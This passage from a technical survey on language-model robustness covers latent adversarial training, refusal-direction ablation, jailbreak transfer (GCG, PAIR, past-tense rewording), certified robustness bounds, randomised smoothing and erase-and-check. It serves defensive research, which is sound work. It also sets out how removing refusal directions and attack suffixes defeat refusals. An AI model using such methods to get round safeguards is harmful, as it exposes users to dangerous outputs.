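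In the original model, the first direction accounted for 49% of the variation and the second for 5%. Embedding perturbations left these shares much the same, at 44% and 5%. After latent adversarial training (LAT), they were 54% and 20%. The paper describes the result as a more concentrated encoding, while the forum summary, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, calls it more distributed. Both descriptions have some basis. The encoding is more concentrated in that the two directions together now account for about three quarters of the variation, up from about half, and more distributed in that the second direction accounts for four times as much as before.

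The researchers then removed a refusal direction from the activations at every layer and position, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. They also tested directions calculated from one model on a different model.

| Model under attack | Original model's direction | Embedding-trained model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | not tested | 10.8% |
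| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 24.0% | 38.1% | 13.7% |
| Trained with LAT | 25.8% | not tested | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more resistant to attacks using other models' directions but more vulnerable to attacks using its own. The LAT model refused 16.9% of requests when attacked with its own direction, compared with 20.4% for the original model attacked with its own, a difference within sampling error. The model trained on perturbed embeddings refused 38.1% in the same test, but only because its own direction makes a weak attack.

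An attacker who has the weights could use whichever direction works best. The direction taken from the LAT model worked best against all three models, and the LAT model refused most often when attacked with it. The study therefore suggests that LAT made the refusal direction easier to find but also made the model slightly more resistant to any given direction. All three models still complied with most requests.

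These results give the mechanism explanation limited support. LAT changed how the model represents refusal, but Abbas and colleagues tested no text jailbreaks, so they could not link the change to transfer. Embedding-space training barely changed the encoding. If CAT also leaves the encoding mostly unchanged, its robustness to text attacks must come from something else, such as a stronger signal.

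The signal may also be narrower than "this request is harmful". CAT always trains on the same refusal sentence, and Labunets found that, in a small model, updates from the loss on a refusal's first token explain the resulting refusal direction. Training could therefore mostly strengthen the model's tendency to begin responses with "Sorry".

### A style of request

CAT's harmful training requests are mostly short commands. The model may learn to refuse requests in that form, which would explain why some trained models refuse harmless commands and answer harmful requests phrased politely. It would also explain the uneven transfer, because a GCG suffix leaves the original command in the prompt, where the model can recognise it, while PAIR rewrites the command.

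Small changes of wording do affect models with ordinary safety training. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) describes how models that refuse a harmful request often comply when the attacker puts it in the past tense. The paper traces this weakness to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, and reduces it in four models by rescaling those heads' activations and then fine-tuning. A style can have its own internal mechanism, so the style and mechanism explanations overlap.

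However, a simple version of the style explanation fails. If the model only had to learn which phrasing to refuse, fine-tuning on the same commands without perturbations should work as well. In the CAT experiments, doing this on Gemma with CAPO's loss barely changed GCG's success. The perturbations must add something, perhaps by helping the model recognise the style even when other text surrounds it.

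Varied phrasing helped mainly when the prompts could break the model. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective of 1,000 generated prompts per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. When the two models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, the first resisted 78% of the diffusion model's attacks and the second 39%. A model trained on a single effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%, more than the one trained on the 16 least effective.

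### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most existing results fit at least two explanations. For example, CAT's resistance to Best-of-N could come from smoothness or from the model recognising a command that the random alterations leave readable. Measurements inside the model before and after continuous training would better distinguish between these explanations.

| Measurement or experiment | If smoothness explains transfer | If a stronger mechanism does | If style does |
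|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal component on plain harmful requests | About the same as before | Higher | Higher for the trained phrasing, even on harmless requests |
| Share of that component a jailbreak removes | Smaller than before | About the same | Smaller if the original phrasing survives |
| Training that only makes outputs less sensitive to the embeddings | Resistance to text attacks improves | Little gain | Little gain |
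| Training on polite questions instead of commands | Similar protection | Similar protection | Protection shifts to questions |

In the numerical example, the mechanism explanation predicts that a jailbreak still removes 58% of the refusal component, but from a starting strength of 4 instead of 2. The smoothness explanation predicts that the component still starts at 2 and the jailbreak removes less than 58% of it. Researchers could test the mechanism explanation by scaling the trained model's refusal component back down to its original strength. If the old jailbreaks then worked again, that would confirm that the extra strength had stopped them.

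The third experiment could start with a model that already refuses plain requests and penalise any change in its output when an adversary perturbs the embeddings, as *SMART* did for text classifiers. The training would include no refusals or harmful answers, so any gain in robustness would have to come from smoothness.

The test for style would need several hundred requests, each written in both phrasings, with a harmless counterpart for each phrasing, so that researchers can tell whether a model detects harm or just wording. The training would be quick, since Fu and Wang's CAT runs on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters took 13 to 17 minutes each.

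## Proofs over regions of embedding space for language models

If developers could prove that a model behaves safely on every prompt an attacker might write, they would not need to know why robustness carries over to text. Researchers have had such proofs for small text classifiers since 2019. These proofs cover attackers who replace words or characters, and they use a region of embedding space that contains every text such an attacker could produce. Proofs for chat models are much harder, partly because of how transformers work and partly because an attacker can add any text.

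### One box for every allowed sentence

Suppose an attacker can replace each word of a ten-word sentence with any of four synonyms. Counting the original word, each position has five options, so there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ possible sentences. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted a median of $10^{31}$ versions per film review.

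They covered all the versions with one calculation. Let $S_i$ be the words allowed at position $i$ and $\phi(w)$ the vector of word $w$. For each coordinate $j$, they take the smallest and largest values among the options:

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j$$

These limits define a box that, unlike the balls in CAT, contains the vectors of every allowed sentence by construction. Interval arithmetic then bounds the network's outputs over the whole box. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, the classifier is right on all of these sentences.

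The region also contains vectors that belong to no allowed sentence, which can make the proof fail. Suppose each position has two allowed words, with the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the classifier calls a review positive if all its numbers add up to more than 5. Every word adds 1, so a ten-word review always scores 10. But the box at each position includes $(0, 0)$, so the lower bound on the score is 0 and the proof fails. If the network first rotates the vectors by 45 degrees, they become $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The score now depends only on the second coordinate, which is the same for both words, so the lower bound is exactly 10.

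Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer in front of the box so that the network could learn this kind of helpful arrangement. Without this layer, they could not train a convolutional network to a certified accuracy above 52.2% on their development data. They also used certified training. The table shows the results for convolutional networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Training | Correct under a search for harmful substitutions | Provably correct under all substitutions |
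|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of reviews on which each network withstands every substitution lies between the two columns. With certified training, that range is at most a percentage point wide. For the network trained on random substitutions, the share could be almost anywhere between 0 and 35%.

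The guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. In a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%, and accuracy on unaltered inputs fell from 83% to 79%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while searching for attacks on them took more than three hours.

### Limiting the number of changes

A box lets the attacker change every word at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, studied an attacker who can make at most $\delta$ changes, either synonyms or typing errors that hit a neighbouring key. Let $x$ be the embedded sentence and $d_m$ the change that the $m$-th possible substitution makes to it. Their region has corners at $x$ and at $x + \delta d_m$ for every $m$. A sentence with $\delta$ substitutions at different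 positions is the average of $\delta$ corners,

$$x + \sum_{k=1}^{\delta} d_k = \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{k=1}^{\delta} (x + \delta d_k),$$

so it lies inside the region. In their sentences from film reviews, three typos could produce up to 1,436,026 versions of a sentence, but a single typo could produce at most 206. The verifier therefore needs only about 200 corners. It passes them through the first layer and uses intervals from there on.

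A million versions is few enough to test one by one. Huang and colleagues did this and compared the result with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to change. They used HotFlip in adversarial training as well. These are their results for up to three typos:

| Training | Accuracy without typos | Correct under HotFlip | Correct on every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
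| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

After adversarial training, the HotFlip attack found no misclassified version of 74.9% of the sentences, but about two thirds of those sentences still had one. This is the most direct measurement here, for text, of the difference between searching a region for failures and proving that it has none. A stronger attack than HotFlip would have found more of the failures.

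The difference was much smaller for synonyms, where a sentence had at most 5,136 versions. The adversarially trained classifier was right on 76.8% of sentences under HotFlip and 74.6% under the exhaustive test. Certified training raised accuracy under the exhaustive test only to 76.5% and reduced ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 81.7%. A failed search therefore seems to be weaker evidence of robustness when there are more possible texts, and a 20-token suffix has about $10^{90}$ possibilities.

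### Regions and meaning

Lists of synonyms cover only a small part of the ways to say something. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) take the example of a chatbot that must admit to being a machine whenever a user asks. To recognise the question in any wording, they turn each sentence into a single vector and verify a classifier over regions of the embedding space. The proof does not cover the step that turns a sentence into a vector.

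They call the mismatch between such regions and the sentences they are meant to represent the embedding gap. A verified region may contain hardly any real sentences. In their experiments, small balls around known sentences were easier to verify but less likely to contain new sentences with the same meaning, and the reverse was true of larger balls.

A region may also contain a sentence whose meaning differs from the original's. Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to reword a user's question about whether the chatbot was human, and one result was a question about whether the chatbot enjoyed conversation. If the embedding places that sentence inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

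Building regions from rewordings helps with both problems. Casadio and colleagues enclose a sentence and its rewordings in a box, rotated to fit them more closely. If two rewordings lie at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, an upright box around them also contains $(1, 0)$, while a rotated one can be a thin strip along the diagonal. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and contained more unseen rewordings. Classifiers were also easier to verify after adversarial training inside these boxes than inside balls.

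MixAT trains chat models on reworded harmful requests and searches a separate small ball around each rewording, whereas one of these boxes also includes the space between rewordings. A box around rewordings of a harmful request would probably contain more real jailbreaks but, like a larger ball, might also include harmless requests.

### Adversarial search inside an abstraction

In latent adversarial training (LAT), developers choose the size of the region that the adversary searches. Balunović and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, calculate the region instead. Their method, convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), trains image classifiers in stages. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write out what happens at stage $j$:

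1. A verifier computes a convex shape $C_j(x)$ that contains every activation the permitted versions of image $x$ can produce at layer $j$.
2. The trainer freezes the layers that lead up to this point.
3. The adversary uses gradients to search $C_j(x)$ for the activation on which the remaining layers do worst.
4. The trainer adjusts the remaining layers to do better there, and later moves on to the next stage.

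Leaving out some additional terms, the remaining layers $f^j$, with parameters $\theta^j$, minimise

$$\min_{\theta^j} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{a \in C_j(x)} L\big(f^j(a),\, y\big) \Big]$$

This is the same min-max problem as in LAT, but with a sound abstraction in place of the ball. The abstraction is a zonotope, which *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) defines as the set of all points $a + Ae$ with every entry of $e$ between −1 and 1. The adversary can therefore search the zonotope by adjusting $e$ and clipping each entry to that range.

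The earlier network $g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ shows why training on unreachable activations can help. Interval arithmetic could not prove that its output stays within the limit of 1.5, because a simple box around its two hidden activations contains the unreachable point $(1, 1)$, where the output would be 2. An adversary searching the box finds this point, and the trainer can respond by lowering both output weights from 1 to 0.75. The output at $(1, 1)$ is then 1.5, and the proof succeeds. The change also lowers the output on every real input by a quarter, although the original network was already safe. (A zonotope would avoid the problem in this small case because it keeps track of the shared input.)

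The guarantee comes from a verifier that runs after training, and it covers only the images on which the verifier succeeds. The adversary's search doesn't supply the guarantee, because it can still miss the worst activation. Fan and Li (2020) point out in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* that a lower loss on these latent adversarial examples does not necessarily mean better certified robustness. In Balunović and Vechev's released code, the verifier is a separate script that can take several days to certify 10,000 test images.

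COLT makes the verifier more likely to succeed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reached 60.5% certified accuracy and 78.4% ordinary accuracy when each pixel could change by 2/255 of its range. When De Palma and colleagues reran it, the classifiers withstood an attack on 65.7% of the images and the verifier proved robustness on 61.9%, leaving about 4% undecided. With changes of 8/255, certified accuracy was only 28.7%.

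These networks had about 2.1 million parameters. Later methods have simplified the training. For small changes, De Palma and colleagues matched COLT's certified accuracy in less than a third of the time by searching an enlarged region of pixels and penalising loose intervals. *TAPS* (2023) trains all layers jointly and reports significantly higher certified accuracy than COLT.

To turn LAT into a method of this kind, developers would have to start from a region that contains all the permitted prompts, compute an abstraction of the activations that region can produce, and run a verifier after training. Computing the abstraction and running the verifier both require bounds that stay tight through a transformer.

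### Attention and depth

Each attention head moves information between positions by comparing a query computed at the current position with a key at every position it can read. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that attention is hard to verify because its scores multiply a varying query by varying keys, not because of the softmax. If each token's vector may lie anywhere in a box, finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard, even with two tokens. A computer can find the worst case efficiently if the query is fixed, or if each position has a list of allowed tokens.

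The result for lists fits word substitution, but it applies to a single head. In the ten-word example, each position has five possible vectors before the first layer. After that layer, the last position may have a different activation for each of the 9,765,625 sentences, so the inputs to the heads in the next layer no longer form a short list.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves the softmax part exactly. When each score has its own interval, the weighted average of the token values is lowest when the tokens with the lowest values have their highest scores and the others have their lowest. For three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2 and scores between −1 and 1, the minimum is about 0.32. There are only $K + 1$ places to split $K$ tokens ordered by value, so the method can check them all. No tighter bound is possible from the separate intervals alone.

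Even this bound becomes too loose as the input gets longer. In a test on artificial data, it certified 18.0% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. With 32 tokens, the best attack still left the correct answer slightly ahead on average, so many of the uncertified cases probably result from loose bounds rather than real failures. On small transformers that classify handwritten digits as zero or one, the method raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8% in one setting, but it certified 1.2% with all ten digits and the same pixel changes.

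Depth makes the problem worse. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer only doubled their width, 32 layers would widen them by a factor of about four billion.

### What researchers have proved about larger transformers

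Proofs exist for parts of larger models. Ataei bounded how far the output of each attention head in the 2019 model GPT-2 small could move in a chosen direction when the head's inputs changed. The bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from a standard verifier. Each bound applies to a single head, and none limits the model's final output.

*BlockCert* (2025) studies TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat. For selected sublayers, it certifies local bounds on how much a small change in the input can change the output. It also gives a computer-checked theorem that combines bounds on individual blocks into a bound on the whole model. However, the theorem relies on an assumed limit on how much each block magnifies changes, and on errors measured on a set of test prompts. The paper explicitly does not claim a guarantee for all inputs.

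| Model | Property proved |
|---|---|
| Shallow film-review classifier | The label stays correct under every listed word substitution |
| Small image transformers | The label stays correct under small pixel changes |
| BERT sentiment classifier, 12 layers | The label is correct on the repaired regions |
| GPT-2 small | One attention head's output stays within a limit |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | Selected sublayers have limited sensitivity near given inputs |
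| Llama 3 and Qwen 3 | Edited models meet constraints on how gradients attribute their predictions |

In these examples, the proofs about classifiers cover the model's decision, while those about models that generate text cover only components or gradients. None of the last three properties would stop a model from complying with a harmful request.

### Free text and long responses

Word substitution keeps a prompt's length and roughly its meaning. An attacker using GCG can add 20 tokens and choose each from the whole vocabulary, so a box that contains every such prompt must span all 32,000 embeddings at each added position.

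To estimate roughly how loose that box would be, suppose the numbers in the embedding table were independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Along a typical direction, the most extreme of 32,000 real tokens would lie about $4s$ from the centre. The box extends about $204s$ in the same direction because it lets all 4,096 coordinates take their extreme values at once, so the bound is already 51 times too high before the first layer. Passing every token through the first operation separately, as Huang and colleagues do with their corners, would remove this error for that operation, but the next one would again have to work with intervals.

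Even with tighter bounds, developers can't require a refusal for every suffix. A suffix can withdraw a harmful request or turn it into a question about prevention, and the model should answer some of the resulting prompts. Developers would instead have to specify which answers are harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

Researchers could try to prove something narrower, such as that the model always begins with a particular refusal. The proof would have to cover every token of the refusal. If a verifier showed that each of eight refusal tokens has a probability of at least 99%, the whole refusal would have a probability of at least $0.99^8$, or about 92%. The model might still comply after refusing. If each of the next 100 tokens had up to a 1% chance of starting a harmful answer, the total chance could be as high as 63%. To keep the total below 1%, the verifier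 would need to prove a limit of about 0.01% per token, for every text the model might have written by that point.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) use probabilities to reason about the generated text. A more modest option is to verify a separate filter that labels each prompt as harmful or harmless before it reaches the chat model. The filter makes only one decision per prompt, so its requirement is as easy to state as a film-review classifier's, but the embedding gap remains.

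### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without computing bounds through the network, so it works with models of any size. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of an input, and the method returns the most common label. An attacker's change has little effect on how often each label appears if it barely changes which copies are likely.

Suppose the random step replaces each word with one of five words from that word's list, and 90% of the copies of a review get the correct label. The attacker swaps one word for another whose list shares four of the five entries. The two sets of copies then overlap by 80%, so the correct label keeps at least 70% of the vote. After two such swaps, the overlap is $0.8^2$, or 64%, and the correct label keeps at least 54%. After three, it might have only 41%, less than a majority, so the guarantee covers two swaps. In practice,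 the vote shares are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes SAFER, a method of this kind that can be applied to any model. In the causal intervention paper's comparison, SAFER gained some robustness only when ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. The paper attributes this to the synonym lists, which connect many unrelated words. Jia and colleagues had noticed a similar problem when they considered giving all connected synonyms the same vector. Following the chains of synonyms would have put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group, including both "good" and "terrible". The causal intervention paper's method adds noise to a learned representation instead, and it certified 76.45% of film reviews.

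One can also add normally distributed noise to the embeddings. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate and the winning label gets a share $p$ of the vote, the label cannot change within a distance of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. To cover a token 0.63 away with 90% of the vote, $\sigma$ has to be about 0.49. In 4,096 dimensions, noise of that size is about 32 times as long as an embedding of length 1, so the classifier would have almost nothing left to read.

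Suffixes are difficult for smoothing too. Suppose smoothing deletes tokens at random, and the correct label again gets 90% of the vote on the plain request. For that label to keep a guaranteed majority after an attacker adds a 20-token suffix, more than 56% of the copies must lose the entire suffix. This requires deleting each token with a probability of about 97%, which leaves one or two tokens of a 50-token request on average.

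For a filter, deleting tokens systematically works better. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20, and blocks the prompt if any of the 21 versions is flagged as harmful. If the filter flags a plain harmful request, erase-and-check must also block that request with any suffix of up to 20 tokens, because one of the versions is the plain request. This covers all $10^{90}$ suffixes without bounding anything inside a network. It doesn't protect against rewording, and a harmless prompt has 21 chances to be blocked by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, erase-and-check would block about 35% of harmless prompts.
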